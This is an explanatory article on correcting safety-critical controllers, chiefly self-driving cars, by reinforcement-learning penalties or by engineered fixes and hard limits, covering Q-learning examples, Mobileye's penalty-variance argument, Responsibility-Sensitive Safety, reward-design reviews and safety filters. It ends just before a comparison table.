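# Reinforcement learning from penalties versus engineered fixes in safety-critical control

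## Two ways to correct a control system after a failure

A control system measures part of the physical world and acts on it. An anti-lock brake measures the speed of each wheel and eases the brake pressure when a wheel stops turning. An autopilot measures height and airspeed and moves the control surfaces. Such a system is called safety-critical when its failure can injure people or do serious damage. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the main scientific advisory bodies of the United States, lists examples including reactor shutdown, train braking, radiation therapy machines and aircraft collision avoidance. The report treats safety as a matter of degree. Risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is, and a system counts as safe when its risk falls below the level society will tolerate.

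After a safety-critical system fails, engineers can try to prevent the same failure in two ways. Traditionally, they investigate the failure, find its cause and change the design. With reinforcement learning, they assign a large numerical penalty to the failure, and an algorithm searches by trial and error for behaviour that avoids it. The algorithm, rather than the engineers, then determines what the system will do next time, and the engineers decide only how bad the failure was.

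Both methods change the controller's policy. The *controller* is the part of a system that turns measurements into actions, such as braking or climbing, and its *policy* is the mapping from situations to actions that it follows. Control engineers often call a policy a "control law." A policy can be a page of written rules, a table of numbers, or a neural network, which is a large formula whose numerical settings (its weights) come from training.

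### Learning from a penalty

In reinforcement learning, the controller receives a description of the situation, called the *state*, at each time step and picks an action. The *environment*, which is everything outside the controller (the road, the tyres, the other cars), then moves to a new state, and the controller receives a number called the *reward*. A *penalty* is a negative reward for an unwanted event. Some fields minimise total *cost* instead of maximising total reward, where a cost is a reward with its sign flipped.

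The algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards usually counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and near 1 distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone that provides wireless coverage. Hovering over a dense crowd earns the most reward now, but when its battery is low, the drone earns more over the whole mission by flying off to recharge.

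The formula that adds up the rewards and penalties is the *reward function*. Bista's reward function for the same drones is

r = w₁ × service quality − w₂ × energy − w₃ × collisions − w₄ × constraint violations

and the designer chooses the four weights. If the weight on energy is too high, the drones save their batteries and serve people badly. If the safety penalties are too weak, the learned policy may break the safety constraints. Nothing in the formula specifies how to avoid a collision. It only sets a price on having one.

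Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is among the simplest algorithms for turning such numbers into a policy. It keeps an estimate Q(s,a) for every state s and action a: the total discounted reward that will follow if the controller takes action a now and the best available actions afterwards. The finished policy takes the action with the highest estimate in each state. After each step of training, the algorithm corrects the estimate for the action that the controller has just taken:

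Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Inside the bracket, r is the latest reward, and max Q(s′,a′) is the highest estimate for any action available in the new state s′. The sum r + γ max Q(s′,a′) is the target, the value Q(s,a) should have had, judging by this one step. Subtracting the old estimate from the target gives the error. The step size α sets how much of the error to correct, so α = 0.1 moves the estimate a tenth of the way to the target. If the step ends the episode, as a crash does, the target is r alone because there are no future rewards to estimate.

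The controller also has to try actions that currently look worse, or the algorithm would never discover that some of them are better. A common method is to pick a random action in a small share of steps. In a simulator, these trials use only computing time, but Bista remarks that a real drone cannot crash thousands of times to learn.

### Finding the cause and changing the design

In the engineering loop, engineers first reproduce the failure. They use the logs to recreate the conditions in simulation or on a test track until they can trigger the failure on demand. Otherwise, they could not tell later whether a change had fixed the failure or the conditions had not come up again.

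Next, the engineers look for the cause. NASA describes root cause analysis as a structured way to identify the causes of an undesired outcome and the actions that will prevent a recurrence. The cause may be a wrong number, a missing condition or the requirement itself, in which case the program followed its specification exactly. The engineers then make an *explicit fix*, a change to a rule, threshold or program that addresses the cause they found.

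A fix can break something else, so before release the engineers run *regression tests*, which repeat earlier tests on the changed system. NASA's requirement for regression testing, *SWE-191*, comes with a warning that "fixed" code often brings new errors. Under its guidance, engineers identify which parts of the program the change could affect and trace each change back to a requirement. They permanently keep the test that reproduced the original failure, so that it will detect the defect if it returns. Retesting the whole of a complex system can be too expensive, so teams usually choose a subset of the tests. For safety-critical code, however, they must repeat all the safety tests, even after a change that looks minor.

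Verification and audit also matter when comparing the methods. *Verification*, done before release, means showing by proof or systematic testing that a system meets a stated requirement, for example that a car stops short of any stationary obstacle it detects 100 metres ahead on a wet road. *Audit*, done after an accident, means reconstructing why the system acted as it did and who changed what. According to the National Academies, developers in many industries present their evidence as a "safety case", an argument that the safeguards in place will keep the system safe in the conditions they anticipate.

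### One crash, corrected both ways

In an invented example, a self-driving car approaches a stationary lorry at 90 kilometres an hour on a wet road. For this state, its controller estimates the value of "continue" at −2 and "brake" at −5, because braking slows the trip and makes it less comfortable. The controller chooses the action with the higher estimate, so the car continues and crashes.

Suppose the designers have set the penalty for a crash at −100 and α at 0.1. The crash ends the episode, so the update is

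−2 + 0.1 × (−100 − (−2)) = −2 − 9.8 = −11.8

The value of "brake" is still −5, which is now higher than that of "continue", so the car brakes the next time it meets this state. This correction did not require anyone to know that tyres grip less well on wet asphalt. But a penalty of −20 would have been too small, because it would have lowered "continue" only to −3.8 and the car would have driven on again. If an action only rarely leads to an accident, the penalty needs to be larger still.

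If the estimates are stored in a table, the update has changed only one entry. A wet road at 95 kilometres an hour has a different row, so the car will behave there as before. Later training spreads the correction backwards to some extent, because the best value available in the crash state has dropped from −2 to −5, and the target for any state that leads to it includes that value. But the correction spreads one entry at a time, and only along routes the car takes during training. Tables also become impractically large. Bista counts 320 million entries for a robot with six measured quantities, 20 levels for each and five possible actions, without any camera images.

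Controllers with rich sensor data therefore usually replace the table with a neural network, in which many states share the same weights. In a toy version with two weights, the value of "continue" is the sum of one weight that applies on wet roads and one that applies at high speed. Both weights start at −1, and "brake" is worth −5 in every state. At high speed on a wet road, "continue" is worth −2, as before. The crash produces the same error of −98, but the algorithm now corrects both weights, since both contributed to the estimate. With a step size of 0.05, each weight falls by 4.9, to −5.9.

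| Situation | "Continue" before the crash | After, in a table | After, with shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, wet road | −2 | −11.8 | −11.8 |
| Fast, dry road | −1 | −1 | −5.9 |
| Slow, wet road | −1 | −1 | −5.9 |
| Slow, dry road | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate for the state that caused the crash is identical in both versions. With shared weights, however, the car now also brakes on fast dry roads and slow wet ones, because −5.9 is below −5, although nobody decided that it should. More training on dry roads would raise those numbers again if the data included enough of them, but it would also shift others. A real network may have millions of weights, so no engineer can list the side effects in a four-row table. Some side effects will be useful. The estimate for a wet road at 95 kilometres an hour will probably improve too, without a second crash, and this ability to generalise is the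 reason for using a network.

Suppose a car that follows written rules has the same crash. Its engineer replays the logs and finds that the program computes the braking distance as v²/(2μg), where v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the grip between tyre and road. The program fixes μ at 0.7, a reasonable figure for dry asphalt, which gives a braking distance of about 46 metres at 90 kilometres an hour. With a wet-road figure of 0.4, the car needs about 80 metres, so it began to brake about 34 metres too late. The engineer adds one condition that sets μ to 0.4 when the rain sensor detects water.

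The new rule covers wet roads at every speed, day or night, including roads no test car has driven, as long as the sensor detects the water. It does not cover other conditions, such as black ice, where μ is near 0.1 and the car would need about 320 metres to stop. If a burst pipe floods the road under a clear sky, the rain sensor stays dry and the program goes back to 46 metres. The regression tests may reveal a new problem, such as a car that brakes earlier in the rain and gets hit from behind more often.

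### When the learning happens

Arguments about penalties often run together three quite different arrangements.

*Learning in service* means that a controller changes its own behaviour while it is in operational use. The car in the example would lower its own estimate to −11.8 after the crash and use the new estimate once it was repaired. Every such update produces a controller that nobody has tested in that form. If the controller also explores, it takes random actions among real people. A standard exercise called cliff walking shows the effect of random actions. A simulated walker crosses a grid beside a cliff, with a reward of −1 for each step and −100 for a fall, and one move in ten is random. Q-learning learns the correct values for the shortest path, which runs along the edge, but the random moves repeatedly send the walker over it. With the same penalty, a related algorithm called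 Sarsa settles on a longer path away from the edge because its estimates take the random moves into account.

Developers can instead finish the learning before release. They train the controller in simulation or on recorded data, switch the learning off, test the result and ship a *frozen policy*, which does not change in use. A crash then does not change the policy by itself. The developers add the crash to the training material, perhaps raise the penalty, retrain, run the regression tests and release a new version. This keeps most of the engineering loop, but a training algorithm works out the change to the policy instead of an engineer. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* makes the same distinction between "learned AI", which stays under the designer's direct control, and "learning AI", which adapts in operation. Urban Air Mobility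 News quotes the agency as saying that the safety work for learned AI can form part of ordinary design and validation.

A learned policy can also run inside *hard limits*, which are restrictions enforced by something outside the policy. Enough reward elsewhere can outweigh any finite penalty, but the policy cannot override a hard limit, however much reward it would gain. In the wet-road case, the engineer's braking-distance rule could sit between the policy and the brakes. Even if the policy still valued "continue" at −2 and "brake" at −5, the rule would apply the brakes. Engineers can enforce limits in several ways, whether the policy is frozen or still learning. A limit can also be wrong, and one that assumed dry asphalt would not have prevented this crash.

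### What each side claims

Those who favour explicit fixes say that an engineer can explain what a new rule requires, test whether the system complies, and record who made the change and when. Aviation's conventional methods, as the FAA describes them, assume that a designer can explain every aspect of a design, and the agency holds the designer accountable, not the software. The National Academies add that engineers cannot inspect a large neural network to find the gaps in what it has learned, and that established ways of validating software fit poorly with a system that nobody built from a specification. They also note that a 5% error rate counts as excellent on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, while critical subsystems may have to keep their failure rate below one in a billion. Traditional engineering also has a strong safety record. At the 2022 accident rate for commercial jets,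 a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before being in a fatal accident.

Those who favour learning answer that nobody can write a rule for every situation. The National Academies report describes roads as an open world, where a car meets obstacles, vehicles and conditions that no one has mapped or modelled, and gives flexibility in such settings as a key reason for considering machine learning in safety-critical systems. On this view, engineers who add a rule after each accident only address accidents that have already happened. A learning algorithm can use experience on a few roads to improve a controller's behaviour on many, without anyone first working out what the roads have in common. It can also find solutions that no engineer would have thought of, because it keeps whatever earns more reward.

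## How large the penalty for a crash must be

In the wet-road example, a penalty of −100 was enough to change the car's behaviour because "continue" led straight into the lorry. But most dangerous driving does not end in a crash. A car can overtake too closely thousands of times and gain a few seconds each time, so an algorithm that maximises average reward weighs many small gains against one rare loss. In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, worked out how large the penalty must be to outweigh those gains. They concluded that a penalty large enough to prevent crashes would be too large to learn from, and that designers should take safety out of the reward function.

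### Too small to matter or too large to learn from

Suppose the total reward for a trip is −r if the car crashes and between −1 and 1 if it does not. If a crash has probability p, the risk of crashing lowers the average reward by pr. When pr is tiny compared with the reward gained from bold driving, the algorithm will learn to drive boldly.

Suppose a driving policy receives +1 for completing an overtaking manoeuvre and −1 for giving up. A cautious policy completes 90% of its attempts and averages 0.8. A bold one completes 95% and averages 0.9 before any crash penalty, but crashes once in a million attempts. A penalty of 1,000 lowers the bold policy's average by only 0.001, so it still scores higher. The penalty must exceed 100,000 before the cautious policy scores higher, or 100 million if the bold policy crashes once in a billion attempts. In general, the penalty r must exceed the gain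 in average reward divided by the crash probability p. Because that gain could be as large as the whole range of ordinary rewards, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues require r to be much larger than 1/p.

Their illustrative target is p = 10⁻⁹. Setting r at 10¹⁰, ten times 1/p, makes the expected penalty 10, which outweighs anything the car could gain by driving boldly. But it also makes the reward extremely noisy. The usual measure of noise is the variance, the average squared distance of R from its mean:

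Var[R] = E[R²] − (E[R])²

Crashes alone contribute pr² to the first term, and the other trips cannot reduce it because squares are never negative. The mean is furthest from zero if every trip without a crash scores −1, and even then its size is only pr + (1 − p). Therefore

Var[R] ≥ pr² − (pr + 1 − p)²

which is the paper's Lemma 3. With the numbers above, pr² is 10⁻⁹ × 10²⁰ = 10¹¹, and the subtracted term is only about 121. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is about 316,000. Everything that separates a smooth overtake from a clumsy one lies between −1 and 1.

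On average the car makes a billion trips before its first crash, and there is a 37% chance that a billion trips contain no crash. To estimate the expected penalty of 10 with a standard error of 1, the algorithm needs 10¹¹ trips, which would include about a hundred crashes. A smaller penalty would not reduce the number of trips needed, because dividing r by ten divides both the noise and the expected penalty by ten, so the same relative precision still requires about a hundred crashes.

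The argument concerns *policy gradient* algorithms, which do not keep a table of values. Such an algorithm runs a batch of trips, calculates the change to the network's weights that would make each trip's actions more likely, and multiplies that change by the trip's total reward. In a batch of a million trips, the chance of a crash is about 0.1%, so about 999 batches in 1,000 contain no information about crashes. The remaining batch contains a reward of −10¹⁰, which changes the weights drastically to make everything the car did on that trip less likely, including the things it did well.

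Programmers often reduce this kind of noise by subtracting a baseline, roughly the reward they would expect anyway, from each trip's total. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the algorithm has to estimate the baseline from the same trips, so the estimate has the same noise. The variance of the update also grows with the number of decisions in a manoeuvre, and a merge in their simulator takes about 250, at ten a second.

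### The penalties researchers chose

In practice, researchers have used penalties that are far too small by this standard. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the reward functions in 19 papers on learned driving and examined ten of them closely. Nine of the ten could be used to compare a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher score.

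A reward function can pass that test and still tolerate a great many crashes. Knox and colleagues therefore calculated an *indifference point*, the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected score. In an invented example, a car gets +10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −100 for crashing. If a share c of its trips end in a crash, the expected score of driving is

10(1 − c) − 100c = 10 − 110c

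which reaches zero at c = 10/110, or 9.1%. A policy that crashes on 9% of its trips therefore scores better than one that leaves the car parked. If each trip is 10 kilometres long, the car makes ten successful trips for every crash at the indifference point. Counting half a trip for the crash itself, that is one crash every 105 kilometres. To demand a million kilometres per crash on the same trips, the designer would need a penalty of about a million. By the formula in Lemma 3, the variance would then be about ten million.

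Under the strictest of the nine published reward functions, driving would still score higher than parking for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17, or 74,000 times as often as that age group as a whole. Knox and colleagues estimated the drunk teenager's crash rate by multiplying the police-reported rate for the age group by 37.

These figures need careful reading because one of the nine functions was for a racing video game, where a small crash penalty is reasonable, and because the calculation omits the discounting of later rewards, which nearly all the papers used. An indifference point is also only the crash rate that is acceptable under a reward function. The trained policy may crash much less often, for instance because a crash ends the trip and forfeits the remaining reward. Still, a designer who leaves the algorithm to trade speed against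 safety has set how much safety it can give up for speed, and the amounts set here were indefensible for a real road.

One practical excuse for a low penalty is that the car crashes constantly early in training, so under a heavy penalty the algorithm would correctly learn not to drive at all. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, or raising the penalty to its proper value during training. This would keep the car from staying parked, but the variance problem would return as crashes become rare and the penalty grows.

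Thirteen of the 19 papers rewarded heuristics for good driving as well as its outcomes, a practice known as *reward shaping*. Some rewarded the car for staying near the middle of its lane, passing other vehicles or steering straight, and one penalised changing lanes. Such signals speed up learning because the car can receive them before it finishes a trip. But a penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving away from an erratic driver. The developers of the racing game acknowledged that their cars did not find the best paths, partly because the reward kept them in the centre of the track.

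Shaping can also open a *loophole*, a way to collect reward without doing the task. Suppose a car earns 1 point for every 100 metres driven and 10 for arriving. If the destination is two kilometres away, the car gets 30 points for driving there and 100 for circling a roundabout for ten kilometres. To find loopholes, Knox and colleagues recommend choosing a trip with some undesirable behaviour, changing it just enough to remove that behaviour, and comparing the two scores. If the original trip scores higher, the reward function is flawed.

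They found no blatant loopholes in the driving papers, and suspected that the researchers had already tuned them away. All eight teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward function by trial and error until the car drove acceptably, much as designers of aircraft collision avoidance systems tune their costs. This resembles engineering in that a person observes a failure and makes a change, but the change is to a weight in a formula, and its effect on the policy depends on the training algorithm, the length of training and the roads in the simulator. The tuned reward function may therefore work only in the conditions the team used for tuning.

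### Desires and a planner that does not learn

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed keeping the reward small and preventing crashes by other means. They split the policy into two parts. The first part learns from reward and outputs a set of *Desires*: a target speed, a position across the road, and a label for each nearby vehicle. The label is "give way", "take way" or "offset", which means keeping clear of that vehicle's path.

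The second part, the planner, is an ordinary optimisation program. It turns the Desires into a path of ten points covering the next second, choosing the path with the lowest score. Departing from the target speed or position raises the score, and so does reaching a crossing point less than half a second after a vehicle labelled "give way". Arriving only 0.1 seconds after that vehicle, for example, adds 0.4. The planner can trade these terms against one another, but it rejects any path that leaves the road or comes close to another vehicle's predicted position at about the same moment, however low the score.

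If the Desires are poor, the car may hesitate at a merge or brake uncomfortably, but the planner should still refuse a path that ends in a collision. The algorithm that learns the Desires therefore doesn't need a penalty of 10¹⁰. To reduce the remaining noise, the method also divides each manoeuvre into a tree of smaller choices, such as whether to change lane, whether to push in or wait, and which cars to let through. Some of these choices can be learned from episodes of 20 or 30 steps instead of 250.

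The paper tests the design on a "double merge", where cars enter from both sides and many have to cross to the other side before the road divides. The policy first imitated human drivers and then practised in simulation, with two groups of cars taking turns to learn over ten rounds. The paper calls this a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment because the simulator, the planner and some of the data were proprietary. It offers videos but no crash rates, so its case for the design rests on the variance argument rather than on a measured improvement.

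### A following distance with a proof

The 2016 planner's limits relied on predicting where other vehicles would go. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) replaced these predictions with assumptions about the worst that other drivers could reasonably do. The resulting model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), formalises five rules: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can without causing another.

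The first rule becomes a minimum following distance. In a revised version of the paper, it is

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

Here vᵣ is the speed of the rear car and v_f is the speed of the front car. The response time is ρ, and a is the rear car's maximum acceleration before it responds. The rear car can brake at a rate of at least b, and the front car at a rate of at most B. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

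For example, let both cars travel at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The distance is then

12.5 + 0.25 + 84.5 − 39.1 ≈ 58 metres

If the rear car could guarantee braking of 6 m/s² instead of 4, it would need only 30 metres.

Whenever the gap falls below d, the rear car has to respond within ρ and then brake at a rate of at least b until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof is by induction, starting with the car at a safe distance. When the gap first falls to d, it is still large enough for the required braking to prevent a collision, and the car either returns to a safe distance or stops. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes unsafe, so the planner does not have to look ahead over the whole trip. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a computer-checked version of this result for movement along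 a lane. Its proof of collision avoidance carries over from the mathematical model to the compiled code.

RSS guarantees that the car will not cause an accident, under definitions of blame that regulators would have to accept. The car can still be in an accident that someone else causes. For example, a car boxed in on a motorway cannot escape if the driver beside it swerves.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also thought a proof was the only practical form of verification. They put the risk of a fatal accident for human drivers at about one in a million per hour and wanted one in a billion for machines. Demonstrating that by driving would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles. They regarded any change to the planning software, even to one line, as creating a new system, so an explicit fix would require repeating the test just as retraining would. With RSS checking each command, however,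 engineers could retrain the part that sets the Desires without invalidating the proof.

### When the hard limits are wrong

The proof assumes the braking rates are correct. In the example above, suppose the rear car keeps its 58-metre gap but its worn brakes deliver 3 m/s² instead of 4. It now needs 86 metres, so if the car in front makes an emergency stop, the rear car will hit it at 13 m/s (about 47 km/h), even though the planner followed the rule exactly.

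Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, listed many ways for this to happen. Brakes overheat or get wet, tyres wear, and a car in a tight bend has less grip left for stopping. The car in front may have unusually good brakes. Few people would want a car designed to assume the worst of everything, because the safe distance on an icy hill is so much longer than on dry, flat road. Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing driving conditions into narrow categories, each with its own strict bounds. The proof then holds within a category if the car has identified the right one. The criticism came partly from within Intel, where Weast worked and whose Mobileye test cars already used RSS.

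Koopman and colleagues also found a flaw in the formula. It compares the positions of the two cars after they have stopped, which is safe only if the rear car cannot brake harder than the front one. Suppose a car at 30 metres per second approaches a heavily loaded lorry at 20. The car brakes at 8 m/s², the lorry at 3, and the car takes half a second to respond without accelerating. The formula requires a gap of only 4.6 metres because the lorry takes so long to stop. But the car needs 18.6 metres to avoid hitting the lorry while both are still moving. The problem arises when engineers try to shorten the gap by using the lorry's actual braking ability. A planner that assumed every vehicle ahead could brake at 8 m/s² would keep a longer distance and avoid it. Koopman and colleagues added a second condition to the formula, an explicit fix to a rule that already had a proof.

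The planner's safety proof also assumes accurate perception, because a planner cannot keep its distance from a lorry that the sensors have missed. The RSS paper treats sensing errors separately and proposes combining several sensing methods, which by its estimate could be validated with about 100,000 hours of recorded driving. Koopman and colleagues object that a run of bad readings always has some chance, however small, of causing an accident, so a proof that the planner is safe cannot establish that the whole car is safe.

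### Making rare crashes common

The variance argument assumes that crashes are as rare in training as on the road, but developers can make them more common in a simulator. If they add dangerous scenes until 1% of trips end in a crash, a penalty of 1,000 gives the same expected penalty of 10 as before. The variance falls from about 10¹¹ to about 10⁴, and the first crash comes after about a hundred trips. If the developers know how much more often each scene appears than on the road, they can scale the results back to real frequencies without losing this advantage. They must also know which scenes to include, and the simulated drivers must behave like real ones. In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues judged that validating such a simulator would be harder than building a safe car.

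Learned value estimates can help too. Suppose one trip in ten million gets into a situation from which 1% of cars crash, so there is one crash per billion trips. A simulator that starts trips in that situation will produce one crash per hundred trips, and Q-learning can carry the low value back to the decisions that led there. The 2016 paper expressed doubts about such methods because they assume that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next, but other drivers' intentions are hidden. Its authors still used a Q function for driving decisions in their 2017 design, so they did not think this objection ruled such methods out.

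Penalising near misses is another way to get more frequent signals. If a near miss happens once in a thousand trips, a penalty of 10,000 gives an expected penalty of 10 per trip and a variance of only 10⁵. But this is reward shaping, with the risks that Knox and colleagues describe, and some crashes happen without an earlier near miss. For example, a car whose sensors fail to detect a stationary lorry may have no near misses before it hits one.

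Risk-sensitive objectives have limited benefit when crashes are very rare. For example, maximising the average reward of the worst 1% of trips gives a crash a hundred times more weight. But at p = 10⁻⁹, only one in ten million of those worst trips contains a crash, and the algorithm still encounters only about one crash per billion trips overall. Methods that explicitly bound the crash rate have the same difficulty, regardless of the violation rates they achieve in experiments where accidents are common.

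Computing has meanwhile made a billion simulated trips affordable. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner et al., 2025) describes driving policies trained in Gigaflow, a simulator where up to 150 road users learn by driving among one another. It reports that a full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days on a single eight-processor machine. This costs less than $5 per million kilometres, so a billion one-kilometre trips would cost under $5,000. The policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving, or more than 3 million kilometres, between incidents. An incident means a collision or leaving the road, and few would be fatal. Even so, 17.5 years is about 153,000 hours, far less than a billion hours.

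That is far better driving than the reward functions in Knox's review required, but the distance between incidents comes from self-play, in which the other road users follow the same learned policy. The policy also achieved the best results to date on three independent benchmarks, and it outperformed earlier systems in recorded real-world scenes with human drivers, although it had trained on no human data. Policies trained in self-play do not always do so well in other traffic. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) tested policies trained with two kinds of reward. The simple one covered only reaching the goal, colliding and leaving the road, while the complex one added shaping terms for comfort and lane position. With either reward, the policies rarely caused collisions among drivers like those they had trained with, but this did not carry over to traffic controlled by the Intelligent Driver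 Model, a standard formula for how one car follows another. Removing the shaping terms, as Knox and colleagues would prefer, therefore did not solve the problem. Gigaflow's developers vary the weights in the reward function during training so that the policy encounters many styles of driving, which the same paper describes as a highly effective solution. The policy then has no single indifference point, and whoever sets the weights for use on the road still has to decide how many crashes a faster trip is worth.

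Training on more varied roads greatly reduces collisions. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), policies trained on 10 maps caused a collision in 42.8% of test scenes with Intelligent Driver Model traffic. The rate was 3.2% with 10,000 maps and 3.8% with 50,000. Human examples helped when there were few maps. With 100 maps, adding half an hour of human driving lowered the rate from 28.9% to 16.8%, while adding three hours lowered it only to 21.8%. Rates of 3% or 4% are much too high for real roads, though the test scenes are not a sample of ordinary trips.

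Other researchers have not matched Gigaflow's result. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to rebuild Gigaflow's approach in different software, with the aim of driving in Tartu, Estonia, but the resulting policies fell short of the original. *TerraZero* (2026) points out that Gigaflow trained entirely on synthetic maps, with vehicles that all handle alike. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies which maximise reward among copies of themselves may fail to coordinate safely with people. Later work has largely answered the objection about the number of trips, but the doubt about the simulator remains.

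### Where Mobileye stands now

Mobileye now trains on a scale that would have been impractical in 2016. *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (Mobileye, 2026) describes a system called Artificial Community Intelligence, in which simulated cars, buses and pedestrians learn by interacting on maps of real roads. Developers add rare, dangerous scenes at high density. *Mobileye Develops a "Social Intelligence" Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Schwiger, 2026) quotes Shashua telling investors that the company can reach "a billion training hours overnight". The 2017 paper described that number of hours as unmanageable for road testing, but Mobileye uses the simulated hours to train the policy, not to prove it safe.

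*Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026), by two of the three researchers behind the 2016 paper, extends that paper's argument about rare events to networks that learn from recorded examples. After T training steps, a rare scene with probability p has moved the relevant weight in the right direction by an amount proportional to pT. Common scenes add random noise because they often have several correct answers and the data show only one. This noise grows as √(T/d), where d is the number of input dimensions. For the rare scene's effect to exceed this noise, T must be at least about 1/(dp²). With d = 1,000, a scene that makes up one example in a million needs about a billion steps, whereas encountering it once takes about a million. The derivation is for a small network with one hidden layer, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua only conjecture that larger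 networks do worse.

A companion piece, *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026), uses the example of a motorcyclist lying in the road. A system that fails in this scene every time may still have an excellent average record because the scene contributes so little to the total error. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose minimising the error in the worst *type* of scene instead. They average this error over many variations of the scene so that one mislabelled image does not dominate. An AI tool called Meteor analyses the driving system's failures and suggests a cause, such as poor detection of people whose legs are hidden. It then finds or generates similar scenes and checks whether the failure recurs. If it does, the scenes go into the training data.

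This approach uses the first half of the engineering loop, reproducing a failure and looking for its cause, but a training algorithm still makes the correction. The paper gives no figures for how many failures the approach has removed or how often a correction causes a new failure.

Mobileye has kept the separation it proposed in 2016. The company says that formal safety layers still govern safety-critical control, and that the slower language-based model that interprets unusual scenes cannot steer or brake. It plans to run its own robotaxi service in an American city from 2027 (Popa, 2026, *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027*). PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving lorries, uses a similar design. Its policy also trains against other simulated drivers, and a separate layer called Guardrails checks each proposed path for collisions before the lorry follows it.

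## Experiments comparing penalties with hard limits

Mobileye's variance argument concerns crashes so rare that an algorithm hardly ever encounters one in training. Simulated robots fail much more often, so researchers can train the same policy with a penalty and with a hard limit and count the violations. Three studies from 2026 did this with simulated drones, walking robots and CartPole, a standard task in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. Hard limits usually performed better than penalties, but the headline figures overstate the advantage, and on some tasks hard limits performed worse.

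### Four ways to enforce a limit

The simplest method is a fixed penalty. Let c be 1 on any step that breaks a limit, such as a minimum altitude, and 0 on every other step. The algorithm then maximises the sum of

r − w × c

where the designer chooses the weight w before training and leaves it alone.

A *Lagrange multiplier* replaces w with a number λ that changes during training. The designer sets a budget d, the share of steps that may break the limit. After each batch, the algorithm compares the budget with the measured share C:

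λ ← max(0, λ + β(C − d))

With a budget of 1% of steps, a measured violation rate of 5% and a step size β of 50, the penalty weight λ rises by 2. It falls when the violation rate drops below the budget. The designer no longer has to guess the right penalty, but the budget limits only the average violation rate. A controller that acts 50 times a second can stay within a 1% budget while averaging one violation every two seconds.

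A *control barrier function*, h, measures the distance to the limit. It is positive on the safe side and zero at the limit itself, so a drone 2 metres above its minimum altitude has h = 2. Every action must satisfy

h(next step) ≥ (1 − η) × h(now)

With η = 0.5, the drone can descend to 1 metre above the minimum, then to 0.5 metres and so on, without ever crossing it. A small optimisation program between the policy and the motors, called a *safety filter*, checks each action. If the action satisfies the rule, the filter lets it through. Otherwise the filter substitutes the closest action that does:

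minimise (u − u_policy)², subject to the rule

where u is the action the motors carry out. To predict h at the next step, the filter needs a model of how the system responds. Models have errors, so engineers add a margin ρ to the right-hand side of the rule. If the drone is already falling too fast for any thrust to satisfy the rule, the filter picks the action that misses by the least, and the guarantee lapses.

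A *run-time monitor* does not adjust the policy's action. It either accepts the action or hands control to a simple backup controller. In the version that Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) tested in *Learning When to Act*, the monitor predicts a critical quantity q, such as tilt, and compares it with a threshold θ:

if |q + vτ + ½aτ²| > θ, use the backup action −Kx

Here v and a are the speed and acceleration of q, τ is the time until the next decision, x is the state, and K is a set of fixed numbers that engineers calculate in advance. Suppose a drone has tilted by 10°, and its tilt is increasing at 40° per second and accelerating at 100° per second squared. In 0.1 seconds its tilt will be 14.5°. If the threshold is 12°, the backup takes over.

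A safety monitor can hand control to the backup controller too late. Suppose a car drives towards a wall at 20 metres per second, its backup controller brakes at 5 m/s², and its monitor looks one second ahead. The monitor first predicts a collision when the wall is 20 metres away, but the car needs 40 metres to stop and hits the wall at 14 metres per second. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) gives similar counterexamples to the common practice of switching when the predicted path becomes unsafe. The monitor has to switch while the backup can still recover, but if it switches whenever the main controller might leave the recoverable region, it also interrupts manoeuvres that would have been safe. Miller and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to decide when to switch, with safety built into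 the reward. In most of their aircraft scenarios, this let the untrusted main controller fly for longer than existing methods did.

### A barrier filter and a range of penalties

In *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) compared a barrier filter with both kinds of penalty. The filter uses a Koopman model fitted to recorded data. This kind of model adds variables calculated from the system's state so that a linear formula can approximate the next step. They trained each policy five times from different random starting points and ran each trained policy for 50 episodes. The table lists the return, which is the total reward in an episode, followed by the share of episodes in which the system broke a limit covered by the filter.

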